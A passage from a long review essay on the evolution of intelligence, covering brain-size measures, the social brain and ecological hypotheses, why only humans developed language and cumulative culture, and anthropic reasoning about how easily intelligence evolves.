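Brain size is easy to measure from a skull, but it is a crude measure of cognition. *Beyond Brain Size*, by Logan, Avin and colleagues, lists the assumptions behind its use, including that brain regions grow in step with the whole brain, that larger brains have proportionally more neurons, and that cognition increases directly with size. Each has failed in some group of animals. Parrots and songbirds, for instance, have small brains with many neurons. The paper also describes mice carrying the human version of FOXP2, a gene that helps people acquire language, which did better on certain learning tasks although the size and overall shape of their brains hardly changed. It compares this with machine learning, where a better algorithm can improve performance more than extra hardware does.

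Brain size has some use as a measure, since Cauchoix and Chaine report that birds and primates with larger relative brains use tools and innovate more often. But the measurements are less reliable than they look. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, compared data sets covering more than 1,000 bird species and found substantial differences in the brain and body sizes they give. Two teams could ask the same question about the same birds and get different answers because they used different data sets.

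The choice of brain measure can also determine which hypothesis the data support. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, combined 44 published analyses of primate brains. Sociality was associated with absolute brain size and neocortex size, whereas diet was associated with relative brain size. In their own analysis, they found that primates in larger groups had a larger neocortex, while fruit-eaters had a larger brain outside the neocortex. Measuring only the whole brain mixes these two patterns together.

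A deeper problem is that ecology and sociality vary together. Shultz and Dunbar recorded which primates innovate, use tools, extract hidden food, learn from others, deceive, form coalitions and break up fights. All seven behaviours loaded on a single statistical factor, which explained 52% of the variation. Primates that do one of these things tend to do the others, so few species have difficult food but simple social lives, or the reverse. This makes it hard to separate the effects of ecology and sociality.

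For ravens, it makes little sense to ask whether ecological or social pressures selected for intelligence, because the two are linked. *Why are ravens smart?* (Bugnyar, 2023) argues that the main problem for young ravens is getting food from carcasses, which turn up unpredictably and which predators or breeding pairs often defend. Ravens solve this by calling others and feeding as a group. Group membership changes constantly, and Bugnyar's observations in the Austrian Alps suggest that a raven can keep track of the ranks of at least 200 other birds. Ravens need to know their companions because their food is hard to get.

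When two pressures are correlated, a regression can attribute their effect to the wrong one. Suppose that brain size in some group of animals depends only on how demanding their relationships are. Group size is an imperfect measure of these demands, with a correlation of 0.7. Diet has no effect on brain size, but it also correlates with the demands at 0.7, because species with demanding relationships eat more fruit. If group size and diet have no other connection, they will get equal weight in the regression. If the correlation with diet is 0.8 instead, diet will get about 1.6 times the weight of group size, and the study will seem to refute the social brain hypothesis even though it is true. The same error can just as easily favour group size when diet is the cause.

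The answer also depends on the data and the model. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) lists 17 earlier studies of primates, with samples of 19 to 186 species, that disagree about whether diet, group size, mating system or something else affects brain size. Grabowski and colleagues argue that the usual way of adjusting for ancestry wrongly assumes that brains adapt instantly to a new way of life. A monkey whose ancestors recently switched from fruit to leaves may still have a brain the size of a fruit-eater's. Their model estimates how fast brains adapt and accounts for how long each lineage has had its present diet and mating system.

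With this model and 128 species, diet and sociality together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size left unexplained. The largest effect of diet was that leaf-eaters' brains became smaller, perhaps because digesting leaves requires a large gut that competes with the brain for energy. This suggests that eating leaves made some primates less intelligent, rather than that eating fruit made others more so. Among primates that do not specialise in leaves, lineages in which several males and females mate with one another evolved much larger brains than those in which adults live apart. Yet group size itself had a slightly negative effect, which seems to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives.

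Grabowski and colleagues also add a third answer to the question that puzzled DeCasien. They found that among monkeys and apes that do not specialise in leaves, brains grew fastest where one male lives with several females. When they left diet out of the analysis, brains grew more slowly in these groups than in groups with several males. Their model is probably an improvement, but a result that reverses when one variable is added or removed is weak evidence by itself. *Why big brains?* applied several models to primates and carnivores and found that brain size was consistently linked to ecology in both groups, but to some social measures only in primates.

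### Is group life a way of solving ecological problems?

Dunbar and Shultz (2023), the leading defenders of the social brain hypothesis, argue in *Four errors and a fallacy* that it is a mistake to treat diet and group size as competing explanations. In their view, animals live in groups to solve ecological problems, whether avoiding predators, finding food or competing with neighbours. The hypotheses differ over how animals solve these problems. An animal can rely on its own trial and error or on its group, but relying on the group requires the cognition to keep it together.

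On this view, diet limits brain size but does not drive its growth. Predation favours larger groups, larger groups favour larger brains, and larger brains need more fuel, so only species that switch to richer food can evolve them. Fruit-eating will then predict brain size even though it did not select for larger brains. Dunbar and Shultz count 18 ways brain size, group size and diet could influence one another, and point out that a regression comparing diet and group size as predictors of brain size tests only a few of them.

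They also argue that predation limits large, slow-breeding animals more than food does. An animal's lifetime reproductive success is

Σ l(x) × b(x)

summed over every age x, where l(x) is its chance of surviving to that age and b(x) is its birth rate at that age. Explanations based on food tend to emphasise b, and those based on groups tend to emphasise l. Dunbar and Shultz cite evidence that differences in survival affect reproductive success more than differences in fertility do, at least in larger animals such as primates. Chimpanzees, for example, do not live in the forests south of the Congo River, although there is enough food for them. Dunbar and Shultz think this is because both lions and leopards live there, and apes can cope with only one of the two.

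The point about regressions is good and applies equally to studies that favour the social brain hypothesis, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. A link between brains and group size would count as a cause, and a link between brains and diet as a constraint, so hardly any correlation could count against the hypothesis. The argument needs independent evidence about the order of events, such as whether groups grew before diets improved. It also doesn't apply to octopuses, which face predators and difficult prey without a group to help them. Dunbar and Shultz's version of the hypothesis is most plausible for monkeys and apes, and their own work on self-control limits that ability's social role to primates.

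### Which pressures do the clever lineages share?

The table compares the six lineages that show some evidence of flexible intelligence. Long life and parental care are more like ways of making a large brain worthwhile or sustainable than problems to solve. Manipulation means having a body part that can handle objects precisely, which lets an animal act on what it works out.

| Lineage | Difficult foraging | Variable habitat | Group life | Long life | Parental care | Manipulation |
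|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great apes | Scattered fruit; some extract food with tools | Mostly tropical forest, with seasonal fruit | Yes, but orangutans live mostly alone | Yes | Many years, mainly by mothers | Hands |
| Corvids | Carcasses, stored food | Often strongly seasonal | Pairs and changing flocks | Yes, for their size | Both parents feed the young | Beak and feet |
| Parrots | Hard seeds and nuts, palm fruit | Varies; larger brains in more seasonal climates | Pairs and flocks | Yes | Usually both parents | Beak and feet |
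| Dolphins | Scattered, moving prey | Varies by species | Yes, often with changing membership | Yes | Several years, mainly by mothers | Very limited |
| Elephants | Scattered food and water in dry seasons | Often strongly seasonal | Families of females and young | Yes | Many years, with help from relatives | Trunk |
| Cephalopods | Hidden, shelled or moving prey | Often complex; change over time unclear | Octopuses mostly alone; some squid in schools | No | Little or none | Arms with suckers |

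Only difficult foraging appears in every row. Manipulation is missing in dolphins, which can handle objects only with their mouths and bodies. Group life is missing in octopuses and weak in orangutans, and cephalopods also lack long lives and extended parental care. Manipulation, group life, long life and extended parental care therefore can't be strictly necessary for flexible intelligence, unless cephalopods or dolphins have less of it than the best experiments on them suggest.

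Difficult foraging may seem to be the main pressure partly because the term is so broad. It covers opening a nut, remembering a fruit tree and chasing a fish, and a biologist could apply it to most predators and many herbivores. The seasonal pattern in parrots, which Sayol and colleagues mention, is more specific, but tests of particular abilities in parrots do not point to any one pressure. In *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, African grey parrots, which eat many kinds of food, waited longer for a better reward than macaws that specialise in foods such as palm fruit. If specialists on difficult food needed more self-control, the macaws should have waited longer.

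The table also leaves out every lineage that did not become clever. Suppose all six clever lineages have difficult food, but so do 80% of other lineages. A clever lineage is then only 1.25 times as likely as another to have difficult food. If five of the six live in groups but only 40% of other lineages do, a clever lineage is about twice as likely as another to live in groups. Group life would then be the better clue to intelligence, despite the one exception. The percentages for other lineages are invented, because nobody has counted the real ones across the animal kingdom. But grouse live in variable habitats, many fish swim in schools, and tortoises live for a very long time, all without becoming notable problem-solvers.

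Even if a feature were much more common among clever animals, it might not have made them clever. Intelligence may have come first and allowed them to eat difficult food or live longer. Some features are older than the intelligence they accompany. Apes, dolphins and elephants all nurse their young because they inherited this from early mammals, so their three entries for parental care are not independent evidence.

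The octopus is the most informative case because it lacks the companions, teachers and long life that the others have. Its difficult prey, often complex habitat and versatile arms seem to have been enough to produce some flexible intelligence. They may not be enough to produce more, since octopuses die soon after breeding and pass on almost nothing they have learned.

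## Why did only one lineage reach human-level intelligence?

Flexible intelligence evolved several times, but open-ended language, cumulative technology, and science and mathematics have appeared only in the human lineage. Language is open-ended because a speaker can convey any idea to a listener who shares the language. According to *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, this requires two features that other animals have only separately: words that refer to things, and the ability to recombine a small set of sounds into words and words into sentences. *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* describes rich structure in whale calls, but structure alone does not show that the calls carry meaning as sentences do.

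Cumulative technology comes from cumulative culture, which Stout and Hecht (2017) describe as the medium in which people grow up, act and think. Science and mathematics came much later, and most human societies did without them, but people everywhere can learn them. Science could therefore follow without any further change in the brain, so the biological question is how people became able to talk and to accumulate knowledge.

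Some researchers think even this overstates the difference. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) cites tool use in crows and other animals, and questions whether human intelligence required an exceptionally improbable step. But the difference to explain is that humans, unlike crows, improve their tools over centuries until no individual could reinvent them.

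### More capacity of the same kind

Human intelligence may differ from that of other animals only in degree. In a 2024 review, the psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argued that human brains can hold and process more information, which improved memory, attention and learning together. On this account, human abilities can look different in kind because some tasks are impossible below a certain capacity.

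An animal with 20 distinct sounds can make 400 ordered pairs but 3.2 million sequences of five. *Cognitive constraints on vocal combinatoriality in a social bird* reports that chestnut-crowned babblers responded faster and for longer to recombined pairs of sounds than to familiar pairs, but showed no such difference with sequences of three different sounds. The birds may have noticed the change in the longer sequences and ignored it, but a limit on processing would explain both this result and why most animals combine no more than two sounds.

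The anatomy fits this account fairly well. Brain size in the human line has tripled over about four million years. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (Arold, 2021) describes the result as more or less a scaled-up primate brain, which grows large mainly because the fast growth of the foetal brain continues into infancy. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the increase happened within species, and that it sped up in more recent ones. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) draws a comparison with artificial neural networks, whose performance has risen greatly as engineers added connections.

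*Reading wild minds* also provides some behavioural support. Seven primate species played simple competitive games against people. Species with larger brains reasoned about their opponents in more sophisticated ways, while group size made no difference. Even the great apes fell well short of humans.

Brain size alone cannot explain human-level intelligence, however, because an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours. Arold notes that *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species from Indonesia, had a smaller brain than a chimpanzee but made tools as advanced as those of human species with brains three times as large. Defenders of the capacity account can reply that neurons matter more than weight, and that *Homo floresiensis* may have inherited its skills from larger-brained ancestors. Both replies are reasonable, but they leave the account without an agreed measure of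 capacity that could be used to prove it wrong.

### A head start in learning from others

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested the capacity account's prediction that, if humans simply have more general intelligence, young children should outdo apes by a similar margin at everything. The researchers gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right and orangutans 59%, and chimpanzees beat the children at adding quantities and at using a stick to reach a reward. On the social tasks, the children got 74% right and the apes 33% to 36%.

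Herrmann and colleagues concluded that children have specialised skills for learning from other people, and later use these skills to acquire most of the abilities that make adult cognition distinctive. On this view, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of those abilities.

The uneven scores are good evidence that the children had a social head start, although the apes had to read the gestures and intentions of another species, and the children had been talking for about a year. The scores are weaker evidence that the children had no extra capacity. The children matched chimpanzees that were on average ten years old, so they may have learned faster. The battery may also be too easy to reveal differences in capacity. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that monkeys do about as well as apes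 on it despite their much smaller brains.

If learning from others made humans different, other primates might show a weaker version of the same process. *Coevolution of cultural intelligence, extended life history, sociality, and brain size* (Street, Navarrete and colleagues, 2017) reported that primates that rely more on social learning have larger brains and longer lives. It proposed a loop in which large brains, group life and long lives encouraged culture, which then favoured still larger brains and longer lives.

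Part of this evidence no longer holds. In 2019, Street, Navarrete and colleagues corrected an error in their body-weight data and no longer found support for a link between relative brain size and social learning, lifespan or group size. Social learning was still associated with longer life across 117 species, and relative brain size was still associated with a longer juvenile period. But the loop depends on a link between culture and brain size, and the corrected data support one only for absolute brain size, which is harder to interpret because larger animals have larger brains anyway.

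Orangutans provide a more direct test. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, where both live under similar conditions, the Sumatrans solved problems better and were more cautious. We would expect this if opportunities to learn from others had selected for better learning in general, but the two species could differ for many reasons other than sociability.

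Dunbar and Shultz, in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, object that group life has too many drawbacks for animals to adopt it merely to exchange information. This objection does not apply to animals that already lived in groups for safety. They also cite a study of baboons in which foraging skill at about the age of weaning predicted lifetime success, so culture had little time to contribute. But baboons lack cumulative culture, so the study provides little evidence about what happened once knowledge began to build up.

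Simulations show that larger brains and richer culture can drive each other's growth. In *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, tripling the simulated population led to larger brains, better learning and a richer culture, presumably because more individuals make more discoveries. Muthukrishna's model also produces runaway growth, but only in a narrow range of conditions. Neither model explains why this process began in our ancestors and not in those of chimpanzees. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* similarly argues that the benefits people get from cooperation today do not explain how it began, because natural selection cannot favor a trait for benefits that come only later.

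### Modelling the growth of the human brain

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to work out which problems could have produced a human-sized brain. They modelled a population of females who each divide their energy between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The females use skills learned and stored in the brain to obtain energy for growth and reproduction. Most of the figures for how much energy this takes come from measurements of real tissue. Each female faces four kinds of challenge, and the researchers searched for the mix that produced the closest match to the brain and body sizes of an adult woman.

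| Challenge | Example | Share in the best match | Usual effect on brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Finding food alone | 60% | Larger |
| Cooperative | Finding food with a partner | 30% | Smaller |
| Competition between individuals | Outwitting a rival | 0% | Larger or smaller, depending on the returns to learning |
| Competition between groups | Two partners against two others | 10% | Usually smaller, but larger relative to the body |

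Cooperation shrinks brains in the model because an individual can rely on her partner's skills instead of spending energy on her own. Competition can start an arms race, but rivals with large brains make energy so hard to get that growing a brain stops being worthwhile. Human-sized brains evolved only when learning had weakly diminishing returns, with additional skills remaining nearly as useful as earlier ones.

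Suppose each new skill requires 8 units of energy. If successive skills bring in 40, 10, 5 and 2 units, an animal should stop after the second. If they bring in 25, 20, 15 and 10, it should learn all four, even though the first skill brings in less. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could produce the second pattern, because a skilled individual can keep learning from what others know. An animal that learns alone may soon run out of useful things to discover.

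The percentages are less informative than they look. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles explain that the model has more than two dozen parameters. Twelve come from measurements, two come partly from measurements, and six have almost no effect on adult size. The modellers adjusted five by hand to match human growth and chose the last three, which set the mix of challenges, to match adult brain and body size. With so many adjustable parameters, a close match to those two adult measurements is not surprising. The percentages are also hard to compare with real life because, as *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* points out, people usually get food by social means.

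In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath (2018) praised the method but noted that the model contains no cultural dynamics, so any role for culture remains speculative. He also warned that some results depend on details such as how skill translates into reproduction, and that it is unclear what a model of humans can teach us about other species.

The original model could predict only the endpoint of evolution. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, revised it to follow evolution step by step. In a simulation that began with ancestors of roughly australopithecine size, brain size evolved from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms. González-Forero concluded that selection acted on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility in the model, rather than directly on brain size. Larger brains evolved because the genes that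 enlarged them also tended to increase follicle numbers later in life.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the model assumes that survival is constant and that fertility depends only on follicles. Only follicles could therefore have been under direct selection, as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge. The genes presumably had both effects because skills learned in childhood bring in energy that later supports reproduction. Many biologists would call that an advantage of a larger brain.

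If the model's steps are roughly converted into years, the simulated *Homo heidelbergensis*, a large-brained relative of ours, reaches its full brain size about a million years earlier than the fossils show. But the model needs weakly diminishing returns only from that species onwards, which agrees with stone-tool evidence of when cumulative culture began.

In the revised model, ancestors with small bodies could lose their large brains altogether under the settings that produce a human brain. The same pressures can therefore have opposite results in different lineages, which may help explain why only one reached human-level intelligence.

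### Why language is hard to start

Culture accumulates much faster if people can describe what they know, but language is useful only if others share it. A crow that invents a better hook benefits at once, whereas the first animal able to combine signals into new messages gains nothing unless others can understand them. Likewise, the first animal able to understand such messages gains nothing until others produce them.

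Suppose that a gene lets its carriers both produce and understand simple combinations, at a cost c. A carrier gains b if all its partners are carriers too, and proportionately less if only some are. If a fraction p of its partners are carriers, its net gain is

pb − c

which is positive only if p is greater than c/b. With b = 0.2 and c = 0.02, more than a tenth of its partners must already have the gene. Below that level selection removes the gene, however useful it would be if everyone had it. If speaking and listening depend on different genes, the problem is worse, because each gene has to wait for the other. Speakers may also lose by sharing what they know, for instance by telling a rival where the food is.

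There are several ways around this problem. Each full sibling of a carrier has about a one in two chance of inheriting the same gene. If 30% of a carrier's exchanges are with full siblings, p is at least 0.15, and the gene can spread from a single family. Listening could also come before deliberate signalling. Apes and ravens already follow another individual's gaze, so others might already have been paying attention when an animal began to signal on purpose. Or the first combinations may have been learned, without any new gene. *Cumulative cultural evolution, population structure and the origin of combinatoriality in human language* argues that social and demographic conditions and existing biases in how people learn can explain some of language's basic features. Genes that made such learning easier could then have spread, much as learning guided the evolution of food preferences in Kawecki's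 flies.

Combining signals in simple ways does not require intelligence. Scott-Phillips, Gurney and colleagues (2014), in *Combinatorial Communication in Bacteria*, repeated well-known primate experiments with a bacterium and found that the effect of two chemical signals together differed from the sum of their separate effects. The rare step is developing a system that can keep producing new messages. *Utterance evolution* divides the route to such a system into four transitions, including more varied combinations and the ability to learn them. The threshold for each transition may be low if each is useful in itself, but otherwise a species could have enough capacity for language and still never begin to speak.

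### A rare combination

Perhaps no human feature is unusual on its own, but few animals have the whole combination. Stout and Hecht trace human technology to the dexterous hands and visual coordination that we share with other primates. Human ancestors also had a voice capable of varied sounds, a diet rich enough to feed a large brain, a long childhood, and groups that helped raise the young. Dolphins lack hands, and octopuses lack a long childhood and group life.

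The combination is less rare if the features tend to occur together. If each of the five occurred independently in a tenth of species, only one species in 100,000 would have them all. If a tenth of species had the first feature, half of those had the second, half of those had the third, and so on, one in 160 would have all five. Biologists have no estimates of these proportions, and they don't know which features a species needs at the start and which it can acquire later.

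Arold finds precedents for nearly every candidate trait. Some dinosaurs walked on two legs and had grasping hands, young songbirds learn their songs from adults, and many animals live in complex groups or care for their young. Arold concedes that early human ancestors had an uncommon combination of these traits but thinks it was not unique, and so looks for another obstacle.

### Can intelligence limit itself?

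Arold proposes that the obstacle is intelligence itself. As a species gets cleverer, its social and emotional life becomes more complex, and the harm from this may outweigh the benefit of the extra intelligence. Capuchin monkeys, for example, use tools and have traditions, but fighting with other capuchins is their main cause of death. Long-tailed macaques on islands in Thailand use stone tools to open shellfish so efficiently that they are running out of them, which may eventually make the tools useless. Arold also suggests that genes for complex brains increase the risk of mental illness, which affects about one person in four.

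In Arold's view, our ancestors escaped because their brains grew very quickly while they were thinly spread, at about ten individuals per 100 square kilometres, so they had fewer rivals of their own species to fight. This is speculative, as Arold says, and it fits poorly with the simulations in which large populations help culture grow. The examples are also weak, because overharvesting might end a tradition without making macaques less intelligent, and mental illness has not stopped the human population from growing enormously. The general idea that the disadvantages of intelligence can halt its growth is much better supported. Ordinary disadvantages, like those Mery's fast-learning flies had when food was scarce, would explain why lineages remain moderately clever for millions of years, even if being cleverer carries no special danger.

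### What would elephants or crows become?

Each explanation implies something different about what would happen if a clever lineage had more time and no human interference.

| Explanation | Elephants | Crows |
|---|---|---|
| More capacity | Could advance if they evolved more neurons in the cortex and could feed them | Would need a much larger brain, which is hard to carry in flight |
| Cumulative culture | Long lives and stable families would help, if copying became accurate enough | Changing flocks offer many models, but parental care is brief compared with an ape's |
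| Rare combination | Have a trunk, a long childhood and helpful relatives, but a bulky plant diet | Have a rich diet and a varied voice, but only a beak and feet as tools |
| Start-up problem of language | Could remain without language indefinitely; close families make a start easier | Could also remain without it; family groups would help |
| Self-limiting costs | Would become somewhat cleverer, then stall | The same |

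Only on the capacity account is time the main thing other lineages lack, and only if their bodies and food supply can support a larger brain. On the other accounts, another fifty million years might change nothing. Elephants look better placed than crows on most of them, but primates were well placed too, and only one primate lineage reached human-level intelligence. The accounts can also be true together, and the evidence best fits a combination in which primates already had capable brains and hands, and accurate learning from others then made still larger brains worthwhile.

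### Was something like us bound to evolve?

Biologists have debated this for decades. In a 1964 essay on the "nonprevalence of humanoids", the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued that humans resulted from a long, specific chain of events that was very unlikely to happen again. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr stressed that eyes had evolved dozens of times, but high intelligence only once among the billions of species that have ever lived.

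*Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) argued that human-like intelligence is not a convergent feature of evolution. Australia, Madagascar and South America were isolated for tens of millions of years, so they served as separate experiments, and nothing like a human evolved on any of them. Lineweaver also warned against inferring a trend towards large brains from our own ancestry, since an elephant that traced its ancestry might infer a trend towards long noses.

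By contrast, Simon Conway Morris argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable once complex animals existed, although he thought planets like ours might be very rare. He collected hundreds of cases of convergence, from camera eyes to farming by ants, and argued that evolution repeatedly produces the same few workable designs.

Mayr's count may make the odds look worse than they are, since nearly all of those billions of species were microbes, plants or small animals with no prospect of a large brain. Only a few lineages ever came close, and the first to succeed may prevent the rest from following. Lineweaver's isolated continents are better evidence, but there were only a few of them, and none had apes. Conway Morris's examples show that evolution often repeats itself, but it has not repeated language or cumulative culture.

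In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell argues that complex minds are a repeatable result of evolution, because arthropods, vertebrates and cephalopods evolved them separately, but that human-like cumulative culture is not. This intermediate position fits the animal record better than either extreme. Flexible intelligence evolved at least two or three times even on a strict count, but cumulative culture evolved only once, and one case is too few to tell whether it is extremely improbable or merely slow to appear.

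## What can we infer from our own case, given that we had to be here to ask?

Any species that can ask how easily intelligence evolves will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, so it may learn little about the answer from its own existence. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, illustrates this kind of selection effect with a telephone poll, which cannot measure the opinions of people who have no telephone.

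Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find prey. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is good evidence that it is not so hard. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because we would find it here even if it evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, an extreme case that Shulman and Bostrom consider. At those odds, the universe would have to be unimaginably large to produce even one civilisation, but some cosmological theories describe an infinite one.

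### God's Coin Toss

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, cannot see the other rooms, and discover that yours is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

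The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were a random member of all actual observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Before you learn your room number, heads has a probability of 1/2, because you would be in some room either way. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, the chance was only 10 in 1,000. So

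P(heads | first ten rooms) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you learn your room number you should think tails a hundred times as likely. A low room number is a hundred times as likely on heads, so after learning that yours is low you should think heads and tails equally likely.

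| Approach | Probability of heads before you learn your room | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

### What the two approaches imply about evolution

If the reference class for SSA is everyone who belongs to an evolved civilisation, all its members will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether it evolves easily or not. Our own existence therefore favours neither view. SSA does allow inferences about other traits. If we thought it equally likely that sonar exists on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours, finding it on Earth would make the 100% figure a hundred times as likely as the 1% figure.

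SIA gives a very different answer. If easy and hard evolution seem equally plausible at first, SIA makes easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution, because easy evolution would produce that many times more observers like us. Evidence from biology could then hardly change the conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if such evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable as easy evolution, someone who accepts SIA should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve.

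SIA does not favour the easiest evolution imaginable, because we live on a planet where intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few observers would be in that position. Advanced civilisations might also simulate enormous numbers of people like us, in which case a few civilisations could account for most observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not with anything like their extreme case.

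Many people think this is far too much to conclude from our existence alone. Neal recounts Bostrom's example of a presumptuous philosopher choosing between two theories that fit the ordinary evidence equally well. One implies that the universe contains about ten trillion intelligent species, the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA will think the first theory a trillion times as likely, and will keep believing it despite almost any experimental evidence against it, since the chance that the experimenters made a mistake or cheated is much greater than one in a trillion. Shulman and Bostrom add that anyone who accepts SIA and gives any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one.

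Rejecting SIA has awkward results too. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a volunteer to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how likely is it that the coin landed heads? SSA without SIA gives 1/2, which the philosopher David Lewis defended, while SIA gives 1/3. If the experimenters repeated this many times, about a third of wakings would follow heads, so someone who bet at every waking would do best by using 1/3. Neal considers the arguments for 1/3 conclusive.

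### Who belongs in the reference class?

SSA also depends on which observers we include in the reference class, and nothing in nature seems to settle that choice. Imagine that every planet with life has 99 animals that can observe their surroundings and, if intelligence evolves there, one person. If intelligence evolves on every such planet, one observer in 100 is a person. If it evolves on one planet in a thousand, only about one in 99,000 is. If the reference class includes animals, the fact that you are a person rather than a crow favours the view that intelligence evolves easily by nearly a thousand to one, but if the class includes only people, that fact favours neither view.

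Neal's main example is the Doomsday Argument. You are roughly the 60 billionth human ever to live. If you are a random member of all humans, past and future, you are more likely to hold that position if the total is a few hundred billion than if it is hundreds of trillions, so you should expect humanity to die out sooner than you otherwise would. Neal calls this absurd, mainly because the answer changes with the choice of reference class, the group you treat yourself as a random member of. Bostrom had compared that choice to choosing a prior probability, which many statisticians accept as partly subjective. Neal replies that a reference class, unlike a prior, does not express beliefs about the world, so it should not influence what we believe about facts.

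Adding SIA to SSA makes the choice of reference class irrelevant, provided that the class includes everyone with your evidence. Suppose that, according to some theory, the class contains C observers, and D observers have exactly your evidence. SSA multiplies the theory's prior probability by D/C, and SIA multiplies it by C. Together they multiply it by D, which is the same for every such class.

### Conditioning on everything you know

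Neal proposes using neither principle. In his approach, you take into account everything you remember, but the evidence you use is only that someone with exactly those memories exists.

Leaving out details of your evidence can lead to mistakes. In one of Neal's examples, you take part in an experiment with 1 to 20 subjects, each number being equally likely beforehand. Every subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you use only the fact that some subject got this sequence, 20 subjects will seem about seven times as likely as one. The correct figure is 20 times, because you were 20 times as likely to be recruited if the experiment had 20 subjects. You get this figure by using all your memories, which are so detailed that somebody is almost exactly 20 times as likely to have them with 20 subjects as with one.

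The same calculation applies to civilisations. If each has a tiny chance e of including someone with exactly your memories, the chance that at least one of N civilisations does is

1 − (1 − e)^N ≈ Ne

A theory that implies a thousand times as many civilisations therefore becomes a thousand times as likely, as it does under SIA. Neal's method gives a better reason for SIA's conclusion, but anyone who found that conclusion unbelievable still will. Neal accepts the conclusion for theories that disagree about how densely observers occur, which is how biologists' theories about the evolution of intelligence differ. For theories that disagree about the size of the universe, Neal thinks the presumptuous philosopher example has no clear lesson.

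The approximation also fails if the universe is so large that somebody with your memories almost certainly exists on either theory, because your evidence then favours neither. This may apply to an obstacle with a one in 10^1000 chance of being passed, since only a vast universe would contain anyone who had got past it. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* also avoids reference classes. It treats a person as all their copies at once and uses ordinary prior probabilities to choose between hypotheses.

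Nobody has settled this dispute. Under SIA or Neal's method, our existence is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The animal record matters most to people who accept SSA with civilisations as the reference class, because for them our existence is no evidence either way.

### Why crows are better evidence than humans

The selection effect applies only to our own ancestors. If a crow's abilities were extremely hard to evolve, our ancestors would still have evolved something similar, but crows almost certainly would not have.

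The table compares three hypotheses to show how much this matters. Intelligence might be easy to evolve at every stage. It might be hard to evolve up to the level of crows and easy after that. Or it might be easy to evolve up to the level of crows and hard to evolve from there to the level of humans. The table starts with equal credence in each hypothesis and uses invented but reasonable probabilities, under each one, that a planet with a civilisation will also have another lineage with crow-level cognition.

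| Hypothesis | Credence before | Chance of another crow-level lineage | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy throughout | 1/3 | 0.9 | About 50% |
| Hard before crow level | 1/3 | 0.001 | Less than 0.1% |
| Hard after crow level | 1/3 | 0.9 | About 50% |

The existence of clever crows lowers our credence that intelligence is hard to evolve, at one stage or the other, from two thirds to about one half. It nearly rules out the hypothesis that the hard stage came before crow level. But it doesn't help us choose between "easy throughout" and "hard after crow level", because both predict clever crows equally well. The credence lost by the first hypothesis is split equally between these two, so even "hard after crow level" rises from a third to about a half.

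The size of the change depends on where we expected the difficulty to be. Someone who began with 60% on "hard before crow level", 10% on "hard after" and 30% on "easy" would go from 70% to about 25% credence in hard evolution. Someone who expected the difficulty to come later, with language and science, and so reversed the 60% and the 10%, would only go from 70% to about 67%.

### Luck in the common ancestor

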